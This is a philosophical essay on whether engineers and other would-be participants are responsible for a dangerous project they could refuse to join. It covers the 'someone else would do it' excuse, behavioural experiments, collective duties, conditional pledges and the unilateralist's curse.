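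McMahan's conditions are more demanding, but they are hard for an outsider to apply. Some soldiers in any army would refuse an unjust order, and others will be ill or will have left by the time it comes. An outsider usually can't tell which soldiers these are and has to judge by the uniform. The soldiers are better placed to know this about themselves, and so are the engineers.

### Five tests for any would-be participant

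These arguments suggest five tests for anyone who might help to carry out a harmful project.

| Test | Question | Someone who fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Did she choose to take up her position or to stay in it? | A recruit whom the army enrols by force |
| Foreseeability | Could she have foreseen that it might lead to such a project? | The donor to the false charity |
| Readiness to comply | Would she probably do her part if the planner asked? | A soldier who would refuse an unjust order |
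| Knowledge | Does she know about the plan and its danger, or could she find out? | A soldier whose leaders keep their plan secret |
| Ability to leave | Could she refuse or resign at a bearable cost? | A conscript who faces death for desertion |

Choice and foreseeability concern how a would-be participant came to be in a position to help. Armies exist to fight, so soldiers can easily foresee being asked to do so. What civilian employees can foresee depends more on the employer. Someone who joins a weapons developer knowingly risks having to work on a weapon, unlike someone who joins a maker of hospital scanners. The employer's record matters too, and McMahan thinks that people who enlist under a government known for flagrant wrongdoing may be to blame for enlisting.

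People can also decide again whether to take part after they have joined. Suppose an engineer joined for excellent reasons and then learns what the director is planning. If she keeps working on the project, she can no longer justify taking part by the evidence she had when she joined.

An engineer's readiness to comply determines whether she is adding to the risk now, and it is the factor she can most easily change. McMahan considers soldiers who would refuse to fight but have given everyone reason to expect them to fight, and he finds this at best a weak ground for liability. Still, if an engineer keeps her intention to refuse private, the director will go on planning for a team of four. If she tells the director now, the director may drop the project before spending any more on it.

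The engineers' case differs most from that of McMahan's soldiers in how much knowledge matters. McMahan can hold soldiers liable for a plan they have never heard of because he is asking what others may do to them. A responsibility to hold a project back is about what the engineers themselves should do, and they cannot refuse a project they don't know exists. Until they have some sign of it, others can expect them only to ask sensible questions about their work.

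Would-be participants often know only part of what they need to judge a project. Lazar stresses that it can be hard for a 19-year-old soldier to judge a war, when his government may hide the facts or surround them with propaganda, and sometimes has good reasons for secrecy. He thinks this excuses more soldiers than McMahan allows. McMahan (2007) argues in *Collectivist defenses of the moral equality of combatants* that the moral risks of acting in ignorance favour refusal over obedience. That argument isn't decisive for soldiers, because refusing to fight in a just war can also lead to innocent deaths. It is stronger when a project can be delayed. If the director won't explain what a component is for, and the answer might reveal a danger to 1,000 people, an engineer loses little by declining to build the component until the director explains.

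What an engineer would lose by refusing affects how much anyone can reasonably ask of her. Lazar notes that Iraqi conscripts faced the death penalty for desertion during both Gulf wars. Bazargan would exempt conscripts who contribute little and would face long imprisonment or worse for refusing, but not those threatened only with a fine or a short prison sentence, because the pressure has to be weighed against the wrong. By that standard, the loss of a salary would not normally excuse an engineer who knowingly helped to impose a 10% risk of killing 1,000 people. That loss might matter more if the danger were small, or if losing the job meant losing her right to live in the country.

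While the director keeps the plan to herself, the engineers are at most slightly responsible for the danger and are not to blame for it. Once she explains the project and asks for their help, they know the risk and can refuse. An engineer who then agrees shares responsibility for the plan, even though she had no part in making it.

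## Whether a contributor who can be replaced is still responsible

An engineer who knows the risk may dislike the project but think refusing is pointless. The director would hire someone else within a month, the 1,000 people would be in as much danger as before, and she would have lost her salary.

People in far more powerful positions have argued the same way. In 2002 the British prime minister Tony Blair said that the country could close its defence industry, but that "someone else supplies the arms that we supply" (quoted in Butterflies and Wheels, *If I don't do it somebody else will*). Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who went to prison for helping to hide Enron's losses, said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO". *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) quotes him as adding that this was no excuse. He compared the argument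 to calling a murder acceptable because somebody else would have committed it.

### The argument premise by premise

For the engineer, the argument runs as follows.

1. If she refuses, someone else will take her place.
2. The project will then go ahead just as it would have done with her, and put the same people at the same risk.
3. So her taking part makes no difference to the risk.
4. Nobody is responsible for a risk if her own act makes no difference to it.
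5. So she is not responsible for this one, and she may take the job.

The first two premises are predictions about one laboratory, and people who use the excuse tend to sound more certain of them than they are. When they say "someone else will", they usually mean "someone else probably will". The fourth premise is a moral principle, and it claims more than it seems to. Bazargan cites the philosopher H. D. Lewis, who held in 1948 that a person can be responsible only for what she causes or fails to prevent. Even that strict principle would not excuse the engineer, because if she builds the part that fails, she has helped to cause the deaths, whoever else might have built it.

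There are therefore two ways to answer her. One is to accept that she is responsible only if her participation makes a difference, and show that her refusal would probably make more difference than she thinks. The other is to deny that responsibility depends on making a difference.

### Counting the difference

Jonathan Glover's article *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) began much of the modern discussion. Notes for a course that covers it, Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), give the example of a job in a chemical weapons laboratory that someone else will take if you turn it down. Glover thought that people often conclude they make no difference because they miscount the harm they do. In his best-known example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each eats one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. On the next raid, each bandit takes one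 bean from every bowl. No bandit now takes enough from any villager to be noticed, but the villagers are just as hungry. Glover concluded that when small harms add up, each contributor does a fraction of the total harm, a claim he called the principle of divisibility.

This principle helps with tiny contributions, but a replaceable engineer's contribution may be large. Glover's remarks on side effects are more useful here. One person's choice can influence other people's choices and start what he called a spiral. According to Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), someone might sensibly vote for a party that is bound to lose in order to keep its support from shrinking. An engineer who refuses may likewise make it easier for the next one to refuse.

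Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), warned against ignoring small chances when the stakes are high. Most of us ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing somebody, but a nuclear engineer should not ignore the same chance of killing a million people. Shelly Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) built on this idea to give a general reply to the claim that one person's act makes no difference. Suppose a butcher orders chickens in batches of 25. Most purchases have no effect on how many chickens the farm kills, but one in 25 triggers the next order and so causes 25 more deaths. A customer who doesn't know where she falls in the sequence has a 1/25 chance of causing 25 deaths, so the expected effect of her purchase is one death.

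The same method works for the director's project, which needs two engineers. Assume that the director is willing and that three of the four engineers each refuse independently with probability *r*. If two or three of them agree, the project can run without the fourth engineer, and if none of them agrees, it stalls even if she joins. She is pivotal, meaning that her choice alone decides whether the project starts, only if exactly one of the others agrees. Any of the three could be that one, so the probability that she is pivotal is 3*r*²(1−*r*).

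Suppose the director manages to revive a stalled project with new hires 80% of the time, so a pivotal refusal stops it for good only 20% of the time. If running the project causes 100 deaths in expectation, a pivotal refusal saves 20 lives in expectation. Before a contributor knows whether she is pivotal, the probability that she is equals 3*r*²(1−*r*), so her refusal saves 20 × 3*r*²(1−*r*) lives in expectation.

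| Chance that each other engineer refuses (*r*) | Chance that she is pivotal | Expected lives saved by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03% | 0.006 |
| 0.1 | 2.7% | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 37.5% | 7.5 |
| 0.9 | 24.3% | 4.9 |

At *r* = 0.5, the director's ability to rehire cuts the expected benefit of refusing from 37.5 lives to 7.5. Still, nobody would think a salary justified taking a job that would cause an expected seven or eight deaths. Even at *r* = 0.1, when her colleagues are nearly certain to go along, refusing would save about half a life in expectation. If a hundred engineers in a hundred such laboratories all took the job because someone else would, their choices would cause an average of 54 deaths.

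The table is also based on a silent refusal. If she instead tells her colleagues why she is refusing, the chance that each of them refuses might rise from 0.1 to 0.3. Had she joined, the project would have stalled only if all three of the others refused, a probability of 0.1%. With her open refusal, it stalls if at least two of them refuse, a probability of 21.6%. Her refusal now saves about 4.3 lives in expectation, eight times as many as a silent one. The numbers are invented, but a spiral doesn't have to be very strong to matter more than her own absence from the team.

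In *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011), Julia Nefsky objected to Kagan's method of multiplying a harm by the chance that one's act triggers it. Parfit had imagined a thousand torturers, each of whom presses a button that slightly increases the pain of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the difference that a single press makes. Kagan thought that some press must still cause a victim to report more pain than before. Nefsky replied that there may be no such press, because the boundary between one level of pain and the next can be vague. If no act triggers the harm, the chance in Kagan's calculation is zero.

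The director's project does have a trigger, since it needs a definite number of engineers. But Kagan's method has another weakness, which the top row of the table shows. With *r* at 0.01, refusing saves six thousandths of a life, and the benefit approaches zero as *r* does. By this method, an engineer has the least reason to refuse when all her colleagues are eager to take part. Each of those colleagues could use the same calculation, so four people could put 1,000 others at risk even though, by this method, none of the four had much reason to refuse.

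In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), Nefsky argued instead that an act can help to bring about an outcome even if it turns out to make no difference, as long as the outcome might still fail to occur because too few people act that way. This can apply to a project that has not begun. While it is still possible that the project will run because too few engineers refused, each refusal helps to prevent it, even one that proves unnecessary or insufficient. If the director already had a full replacement team under contract, refusing would no longer help in this sense.

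Another of Parfit's replies gives up the fourth premise but keeps the focus on harm. Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither made a difference to whether he died, yet it would be absurd to say that neither did wrong. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if the act alone harms nobody. The engineers are in a similar position if all four agree, since any one of them could drop out without affecting the project.

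Parfit had to say which people belong to the set, because otherwise one could add an innocent passer-by to any pair of killers. He chose the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. If "smallest" means having the fewest members, this group is the director alone, and every engineer escapes responsibility. A better reading is any blocking group, so that each trio of engineers counts as well. Even on this reading, if the director could certainly hire a new team, the present engineers could not prevent the harm by all refusing, and the group would again be the director alone.

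### Taking part without making a difference

Christopher Kutz avoids this problem by basing accountability on what people intend. In *Complicity* (2000), he argues that someone who intentionally takes part in a wrong that others do is accountable for it, whether or not her own part made any difference. One of his main examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. Thousands of airmen took part, and the firestorm would have been much the same without any one of them. Kutz thinks each airman is still accountable for what they did together, because each meant to do his part.

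An engineer who agrees to work on the project has an intention of this kind. She may not care whether it succeeds and may know that ten other people applied for her job, but she still means to do her part in running it. On Kutz's view, the other applicants don't affect her accountability.

Before the project starts, his principle gives her a reason to stay out of it but not much reason to stop it. If she resigns and a keener engineer replaces her, she has avoided taking part, but the 1,000 people are no safer. If she instead calculates how many lives her choice would save, she has to consider their safety, but she may conclude that joining is permissible. She has reason to consider both the principle and the calculation, because it can be wrong for her to join a project that she could not have prevented.

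Unlike Kutz, John Gardner argues in *Complicity and Causality* (2007) that the only way to participate in another person's wrong is to contribute to it causally. A replaceable engineer can still meet this condition, because a person can cause something without being indispensable to it. A hired killer causes his victim's death even if a rival was waiting to take the contract. Similarly, an engineer who builds a working part of the project contributes to what it does, even if someone else was willing to build that part.

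Gardner and Kutz would disagree about someone who joins and then contributes nothing, such as Bazargan's sleeping look-out. On Gardner's view, she is an accomplice to the murders only if her agreement had some influence, perhaps by encouraging the other robbers. His view also implies that an engineer is not yet an accomplice to anything while the project is only a plan. If the director cancels the project, the finished designs will have contributed to no deaths. But the engineer cannot know that the director will cancel, and must decide whether to contribute before the designs exist.

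Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) that how complicit a person is depends on how bad the main wrong is, how freely and knowingly she contributed, how central her contribution was, and whether she shared the wrongdoers' purpose. On their view, she can be complicit even if the wrong would have happened without her, as long as her contribution could have been essential in some reasonably likely course of events.

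Replaceability affects only one of these factors, centrality, and does not always reduce it to zero. With *r* at 0.5, an engineer who agrees has a 37.5% chance of being the one without whom the project would have stalled. She can calculate this in advance, which makes Lepora and Goodin's test easier to use at this stage than one that depends on who turns out to be essential. If the director could replace her the same afternoon, her contribution would be less central, but the risk would be just as bad and she would be contributing to it just as knowingly.

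Lepora and Goodin also distinguish being complicit from acting wrongly overall. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, aid workers fed refugees in camps that the killers partly controlled, and some of the food and money helped the killers regroup. An aid worker who knew this was complicit to some degree, but might still have been right to stay because the refugees would otherwise have starved. The engineer cannot claim any comparable good, because the project's benefits do not justify its risk.

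One difficulty remains for anyone who holds that a contributor can be responsible without making a difference. Roth (2020), in *Collective Responsibility and Entitlement to Collective Reasons for Action*, argues that people are not to blame for something if they were never in a position to act on the reasons for preventing it. He discusses schoolchildren who hold a classmate back until he misses his bus and has to walk home. If there are enough of them that the boy would still miss the bus if any one child let go, it is unclear how sparing him the walk could be any child's reason to let go. Roth suggests that an individual can be entitled to act on a reason that belongs to several people together, though he only sketches a defence.

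The engineer may not need such an ambitious theory. She can decline because she does not want to help impose an unjustified risk on 1,000 people, which is a reason about her own conduct. She would need a shared reason only if she refused in order to stop the project while believing that her refusal could not stop it.

### How people use the excuse

Economists have tested whether people behave worse when they think their choice will not matter. In the main experiment by Falk and colleagues, 252 people, most of them students, chose between receiving €10 and saving the life of a healthy mouse. They first watched a video of mice dying in a gas chamber. Participants learned afterwards that laboratories had no use for the mice and would have killed them all without the experiment.

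In one condition, 124 people each decided alone about one mouse, and 46.0% chose the money. In the other, 128 people decided in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. Each person who chose the money received €10, but if even one did, all eight mice died. In these groups, 58.6% chose the money, and every group lost its mice. The increase is modest and only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). But the people in groups were deciding about eight mice instead of one, which should have made them more reluctant. Falk and colleagues estimate that only 8.9% would have killed eight mice for €10 if they had decided alone.

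The participants also estimated the chance that all seven others had chosen to save the mice, which is the chance of being pivotal. The lower their estimate, the more likely they were to take the money. About 18% of those who were certain they could not make a difference refused the money anyway.

Falk and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a charity for children with cancer. People deciding alone could keep €10 or give the charity €15, and 39.7% kept the money. In groups of eight, where a single selfish choice destroyed a joint donation of €120, 58.3% kept the money, and no group made a donation. When the groups played again, after learning that someone had destroyed the donation, the share who kept the money rose by 12.5 percentage points, but it hardly changed among people who decided alone.

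Another 240 people decided one after another, knowing what those before them in their group had done. Of these, 32% chose the money when the donation was still intact, and about 95% did once somebody had destroyed it. In the first round, people who went first were no more selfish than people who decided alone, but in the second round 77% of those who went first took the money.

These results can be read partly in the participants' favour. In the first round of the simultaneous charity game, 41.7% of people chose to donate, so the chance that seven others would all do so was about 0.22%. A person who gave up her €10 therefore increased the expected donation by 0.22% of €120, or 26 cents, far less than the €15 that Kagan's kind of averaging would suggest. Most participants overestimated their influence, and if only the expected difference matters, keeping the money was reasonable. But each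 person's influence was small only because so many others were willing to destroy the donation. Falk and colleagues describe a "moral unraveling", in which a few people who would behave badly anyway give an excuse to those next most inclined to do so, who in turn give one to others.

Some people seem willing to pay for the excuse that their own choice did not decide the result. *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2024) reports that almost a third of the participants in an experiment by Falk and Szech (2016) gave up money to make their own choice less likely to be decisive.

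It is less certain whether a clear moral rule weakens the excuse. Bartling and Özdemir ran a series of experiments in which someone else might take a selfish opportunity if the participant passed it up. In their 2017 working paper, *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, they reported that people did not use the excuse where a social norm condemned the selfish act. Where there was no such norm, people were more inclined to act selfishly if another person could do so instead. In the 2023 version, which has the same title, they wrote more cautiously that their data were consistent with the possibility that a clear norm can limit the excuse.

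Ziegler and colleagues found that a norm may not be enough to stop people from contributing to harm when others can replace them. Five buyers and five sellers traded in a laboratory market where each unit sold cancelled a €1.50 donation for measles vaccines. When each trader could buy or sell only one unit, holding back could reduce total sales. When any trader could serve the whole market, those who held back could expect someone else to make the trade. In that version, 83% of traders tried to make even the least profitable deals, which left buyer and seller only cents to share. Only 16% did so when each could trade one unit, and 32% when each could trade three.

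When Ziegler and colleagues asked 1,022 participants about taking €1 for oneself instead of giving €1.50 to the charity, 841 called it socially inappropriate. Disapproval of trading was about the same in every type of market, so the freedom to replace one another changed what participants did much more than what they thought was right. The researchers also gave some traders information from earlier sessions that led them to expect others to be active. Those traders became more active themselves, which is better evidence that beliefs affect choices than a correlation between the two.

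Studies outside laboratory markets have found smaller effects. Danzer and Holzmann (2025), in *Excuse My Behavior*, asked 2,369 Germans to choose between cheaper products and less polluting ones, with real money and real carbon offsets at stake for some of them. Those who read that someone else might take the flight if they did not were 5.5 percentage points more likely to choose it over the train than those who read nothing. The effect was similar but statistically weaker for cotton shirts, and not significant for apples. These results are preliminary. A different excuse, that a seat might go to waste, raised the share choosing the flight by 12.1 points.

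The experiments give good evidence that people take the excuse seriously, though no participant was deciding whether to risk human lives. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, also found that when people judge others, they hold someone more responsible for an outcome if that person would have been harder to replace. But these findings describe how people behave and judge, and the traders in Ziegler's market show that people can use an excuse they would not defend.

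### When the excuse succeeds

The excuse is strongest against the charge that someone could have prevented the harm. If the director had a replacement team waiting, it would be unfair to tell an engineer that 1,000 people were in danger because she failed to stop the project. It would also be hard to insist that she refuse if refusing would ruin her. With *r* at 0.01, her refusal would save six thousandths of a life in expectation, and that alone could not oblige her to refuse if she would lose the right to live in the country. The reasons that Kutz and Gardner give would still count against her joining, but someone who gives in under such pressure deserves much more sympathy than someone who wants the pay.

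The defence that someone else would have done the work can also succeed completely for people who are only marginally involved in a project. The electrician who services the whole building doesn't intend to help run the project, and his work is much the same as it would be for any other tenant. The strongest complaint against him is that he could have delayed the project by walking out, and that complaint is very weak if another electrician would have come the same day. The engineers are in a different position because their work has no purpose except to make the project run.

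Some people, including some who build AI, extend this excuse by claiming that whoever replaced them would do more harm. In 2016 the British minister Boris Johnson defended arms sales to Saudi Arabia by saying that other countries would supply the arms instead, with fewer scruples about humanitarian law. Falk and colleagues remark that arguments of this type may often be excuses rather than sound justifications. Johnson was claiming that British sales made things better, not just that they made no difference, and that claim needs its own evidence. An engineer who says that she would be more careful than her replacement has to show that her care would reduce the risk by more than her refusal would.

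The first premise, that someone else would do the work, is often doubtful. An engineer can ask who would replace her, how long finding that person would take and whether they could do the work as well. Even a six-month delay may save lives if it gives someone time to find a safer design or an inspector time to visit. The director's behaviour is also evidence, since a director who offers a large pay rise to an engineer thinking of leaving probably does not believe that anyone could do the job.

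## How a duty to hold back can fall on a group when no member can stop the project alone

Suppose the director refuses to cancel, has nobody else to hire and has told all four engineers about the danger. Any three of them can stop the project by refusing, but no single engineer can. Most philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what she cannot do. Each engineer can keep out of the project, but she cannot stop it alone, so it seems that stopping it cannot be her duty. Yet the four engineers are in the same building and together could remove the danger to 1,000 other people by tomorrow.

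### Whose duty it is

In *The Possibility of Collective Moral Obligations* (2020), Anne Schwenkenbecher discusses ten passers-by who see a motorcyclist trapped under a burning car. None can lift the car alone, but together they can without undue risk. She calls this "joint necessity". It is strict if the task needs everyone available and wide if there are people to spare. The engineers' case is wide, since three of the four are enough. This makes the duty harder to assign, because there are four possible trios and no obvious reason to pick one.

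Virginia Held argued in 1970 that even unorganised strangers can be to blame as a group. In one of her examples, three pedestrians find a man trapped in a collapsed building who needs a tourniquet on his bleeding leg. They cannot settle what to do first or how to organise, so nobody helps him. Held concludes that the group is responsible for failing to organise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which retells the example, objects that only the three individuals are to blame, since the man needed one sensible person to take charge. Schmid, in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, is closer to Held. He thinks strangers can share blame for failing to team up if they had the right practical knowledge of what they should do together. The engineers have that knowledge, because they know that three refusals would be enough.

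Stephanie Collins denies that an unorganised group can have duties. In *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013), she argues that when only an organised group could do what is needed and no such group exists, individuals have duties to take steps towards forming one. Once formed, the group has the duty to act. In *The Tripartite Model*, the first chapter of her book *Group Duties* (2019), she says that members of unorganised groups have "coordination duties", which are duties to act in response to one another with the aim of producing a particular result. On this view, an engineer who learns that the project is dangerous ought to start organising the other would-be participants.

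A drawback of this view is that until the four engineers have organised, they have no duty to stop the project, either individually or together. Schwenkenbecher raises the same objection in the case of the motorcyclist, whom nobody would have a duty to free, although everyone would have a duty to contribute. The philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith, who holds a similar view to Collins, accepts this result for the sake of a simpler theory.

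Björnsson, in *Group duties without decision-making procedures*, also doubts that a group must organise before it can have a duty. He imagines strangers on a beach who save a swimmer by forming a human chain. One wades in, others follow, and each coordinates with her neighbours, but they never commit to a decision-making procedure. He suggests that such a group can have a duty that derives from its members' duties.

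Schwenkenbecher herself thinks the four engineers hold the duty jointly. In her view, one person can't have such a duty alone, just as one person can't play a duet. People have a joint duty if they can take the best option only together and each has sufficient reason to rank it first. Each then also has individual duties that follow from it, such as finding out who else is willing. In *Joint Moral Duties* (2014), she conceded that strangers rarely meet these conditions. The engineers are better placed to meet them because they work together and can talk.

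Other philosophers reject group duties of every kind. R. S. Downie, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argued that collectives cannot have moral faults because they do not make moral choices. But this objection is mainly about blame, and the encyclopedia notes that forward-looking responsibility is less controversial on this point.

Held's, Collins's and Schwenkenbecher's theories differ little on what an engineer should do this week. On all three, she should talk to her colleagues, tell them she is willing to refuse, and refuse with them if enough agree. The theories differ more about what went wrong if all four engineers do nothing. On Collins's view, each has neglected a duty to organise. In *What Collective Obligations Mean for Individual Agents* (2021), Schwenkenbecher holds that people who all fail to act on a joint duty can be jointly to blame. That seems closer to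 the complaint the 1,000 people would have, which is that the engineers let the project run, not that they failed to organise.

Rescue cases also understate what the engineers owe, because the engineers would help create the danger, whereas the passers-by did not put the motorcyclist under the car. Kahn, in *Injustice and collectivization in world politics*, argues that people who are likely to contribute to structural injustice have precautionary duties now to prevent their own contribution. By the same reasoning, an engineer at the laboratory who expects to give in to pressure next month has good reason to look for allies now.

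### When the group is a company

The laboratory as a whole is already organised because it has a way of making decisions, even if the director makes them all. Collins counts a group as organised even when one member dictates what it does, so she would say that the laboratory itself can have a duty to cancel the project. Each employee would then have a "membership duty" to use her role to help the laboratory fulfil that duty. An engineer could put the 10% figure in the safety report, object at a planning meeting or decline to approve a component.

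Official channels may not be enough, since they all lead to a director who has made up her mind. The engineers may then have to form a second group with no established procedure. Lacking a procedure need not make them slow. Björnsson points out that strangers on a beach can reach a decision very quickly, while some parliamentary procedures take years.

A company's duty also cannot replace the duties of the people who work there. Roth describes a low-level administrator in a giant organisation who keeps it running without understanding its purpose. Holding the organisation responsible as a single agent does not explain what he is responsible for, and may even seem to excuse him.

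### The engineers' choice as a game

Suppose the four engineers must decide separately on the same morning, and anyone who refuses will lose her job whatever happens to the project. Each cares enough about the 1,000 people that stopping the project is worth 10 points to her, while her job is worth 1. Her results are as follows.

| Number of other engineers who refuse | Her result if she takes part | Her result if she refuses |
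|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 9 |
| 3 | 10 | 9 |

An outcome is stable if nobody could do better by changing only her own choice. It is stable for all four to take part, because an engineer who refused alone would lose her job and stop nothing. It is also stable for exactly three to refuse, because any one of them who went back to work would save her job but restart the project. Refusal by all four is less stable, because any one engineer could return to work and keep her job without restarting the project. The director could remove that temptation by letting them all keep their jobs once the project had stopped.

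All four engineers would prefer three refusals to none, including the three who would lose their jobs. Whether three of them refuse depends on what they expect of one another. An engineer's chance of being pivotal is still 3*r*²(1−*r*), where *r* is each colleague's chance of refusing. Refusing is worth the loss of her job only if that probability is above one in ten, which requires *r* to be between about 20% and 96%. If each engineer thinks the others are only 10% likely to refuse, they will all go to work, even though each values stopping the project ten times as much as keeping her job. The game leaves out any reason an engineer has to stay out of the project other than to stop it, and such a reason would make refusing more attractive.

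In *Collective Moral Obligations* (2019), Schwenkenbecher traces the problem to the way people reason. Suppose two hikers find a third trapped under a fallen tree that they can lift only together. If each thinks, "I ought to help if the other does", neither has a duty until the other acts, and both can walk away without violating one. She thinks the hikers should instead identify the best result they can reach together and then work out their own parts in it. She argues that people often do reason this way. Most of us would try to persuade a reluctant second hiker rather than treat his reluctance as fixed.

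But an engineer who refuses alone loses her job, while a hiker who tries to lift the tree alone wastes only a minute. So the engineer cannot simply assume that the others will do their part.

Aas (2015), in *Distributing Collective Obligation*, discusses a case in which only the Roman emperor Caligula's bodyguards can remove him. No guard can do it alone, surveillance prevents them from planning together, and a failed attempt would be disastrous for whoever made it. Aas thinks that the guards together ought to assassinate Caligula, but that no single guard ought to begin. Each must instead be ready to act once he is sure enough that the others will. If some of the guards would in fact falter, only those who were truly ready have done their duty, even though all of them behaved the same way outwardly.

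Each member of the group must be willing to act once the others are willing, without waiting for them to act first. Robert Goodin, whose argument Aas takes up, warns that people who don't care can "let each other off the hook" if each has to act only when the others do. Even two engineers who sincerely think "I will if you will" could wait for each other until the project starts.

### Pledges, signals and early warnings

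A conditional pledge gives the engineers a way to do this. Suppose each can sign a promise to refuse if at least three of them sign by Friday. An engineer then has to wait only for signatures, not for someone to risk her job by refusing, and she loses nothing by signing if too few others do. In the game above, signing is better than not signing unless each of her colleagues is more than about 96% likely to sign, in which case they probably don't need her.

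This calculation depends on the director never seeing an incomplete list. If she might see one, the first person to sign takes a risk, and the engineers may need to ask a lawyer outside the laboratory to hold the signatures until there are three.

Talking openly can help even without a pledge. If it raises each colleague's chance of refusing from 10% to 30%, as an open refusal did in the earlier example, an engineer's chance of being pivotal reaches 18.9%, which is enough to make refusing worthwhile. Collins argues in *Beyond Individualism* that individuals have duties to signal that they are willing to coordinate with others.

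Sending such a signal safely can be hard. Lawford-Smith argues that the German army had no duty to assassinate Hitler, because too few officers could let one another know that they were willing. Aas replies that this depends on whether the officers could have removed the obstacle. Suppose part of the problem was a code of honour that forbade the lies they needed to evade the secret police. They ought to have given up the code and then let one another know that they were willing, provided that they could give it up and the plot was not too dangerous for its chance of success.

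Schwenkenbecher, in *Getting Our Act Together* (2021), recalls that surveillance was pervasive in East Germany, where she grew up, and that protests took off only once there was a critical mass of people. She thinks members of a small group can often keep a joint effort going by reassuring one another, whereas members of a large, unstructured group may not know who else belongs to it. Four engineers should find it fairly easy to reassure one another, unless they never discuss the director's decisions.

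An early warning helps too. If one engineer discovers the risk in January and tells the others that week, they have time to check her figures, argue about them and sign. If she waits until the week before the start, they may have to decide before they are sure she is right.

Some pledges fail because people sign to please their colleagues and then go to work anyway. If each signer has a 90% chance of keeping her word, three signatures produce the three refusals needed to stop the project only 73% of the time. If fewer than three refuse, anyone who kept her word loses her job without stopping the project. With four signatures, the chance of at least three refusals rises to 95%. But if the pledge required all four signatures, any one engineer could block it by not signing.

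A deadline gives people a reason to sign now instead of waiting to see who else does, but the director can bring the start forward, and too few people may sign in time. If only two have signed by Friday, they are released from the promise, though each still has her own reasons not to take part.

People who never sign are a bigger problem. Suppose, as before, that the director can revive a stalled project 80% of the time. Three refusals are then worth only 2 points to each engineer instead of 10. Without a pledge, refusing is worthwhile only if she has a better than even chance of being pivotal, and that chance never exceeds 44%, whatever the value of *r*. Signing still makes sense if each colleague is less than 75% likely to sign, but the engineers would do better to persuade likely replacements to join the pledge, perhaps through a professional association. Even that would not stop a second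 laboratory from running the same project with its own staff.

### When any one party can start the project alone

Suppose five laboratories could each run the project, and each wants to go ahead only if it would do more good than harm. In fact, it would do more harm. Each laboratory studies the danger honestly and has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging the project safe. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one starts the project is 41%. With twenty laboratories, that chance would be 88%.

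Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. They compare it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's worth. The curse can arise even when nobody is selfish or biased. As a group grows, its average estimate tends to become more accurate, but its most optimistic estimate becomes more extreme, and the most optimistic member is the one who acts. In 1859, for example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, but the grazier Thomas Austin had a dozen or two sent from England, expecting them to do little harm. They multiplied into a pest that destroyed large areas of farmland.

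In the general model, each party estimates the project's true value, *V*, with a random error, and starts the project if its estimate is above zero. If there are *N* parties and *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is below *x*, the chance that somebody starts the project is 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*. Suppose the errors are normally distributed and the true value is one standard deviation below zero. Each party then has a 16% chance of wrongly judging the project worthwhile, and with four parties the chance that somebody starts it is about a half.

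To counter the curse, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity". A party in this position should become less willing to act alone, enough to offset the group's extra tendency to act. The obvious first step is for the laboratories to share their evidence and reasoning. But they may not know who the others are, the evidence may be dangerous to spread, and people often still disagree after a full discussion.

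A laboratory can also correct its own estimate without talking to the others. Its decision to start matters only if the other four hold back, so it should ask what it would believe if all four had judged the project dangerous. Suppose the project was equally likely to be safe or dangerous before anyone studied it, and each laboratory judges correctly 90% of the time. A laboratory that judges the project safe would be 90% confident that it is safe, based on its own judgment alone. If it assumes that the other four have judged the project dangerous, its confidence should fall to about 0.14%.

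*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that agents who allow for their own fallibility are less exposed to the unilateralist's curse, so the curse is not a flaw that affects every kind of agent. Bostrom and colleagues agree that sufficiently rational agents could manage the curse this way, but doubt that real people can usually do the calculation.

Their remaining remedy is to leave the decision to someone else, such as an existing legal authority or a majority of those able to start the project. A laboratory that loses the vote may still believe it was right, so they sum up this remedy as "comply in action, defy in thought". The table compares four ways for the five laboratories to decide, assuming each laboratory is also 10% likely to mistake a safe and worthwhile project for a dangerous one.

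| Rule | Chance that a harmful project starts | Chance that a worthwhile project is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Each laboratory decides for itself | 41% | 0.001% |
| One laboratory decides for all five | 10% | 10% |
| The five take a majority vote | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Any laboratory can veto the project | 0.001% | 41% |

When any one party can veto a project, the unilateralist's curse works in reverse, and the most pessimistic party decides. Bostrom and colleagues cite the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. The director can veto her own project, so whether it goes ahead depends heavily on her judgement. The engineers' power is more like a vote, since one engineer who wrongly refuses to take part cannot stop a good project.

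Voting does so well in the table because the laboratories make their mistakes independently. If all five rely on the same faulty estimate of the risk, they will probably all vote the same way. It is also unclear who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some parties may be unable to start a project because they thought it a bad idea and never developed the means. Limiting the vote to those who can start the project would exclude these parties and favour the optimists. It would also exclude the people the project might harm.

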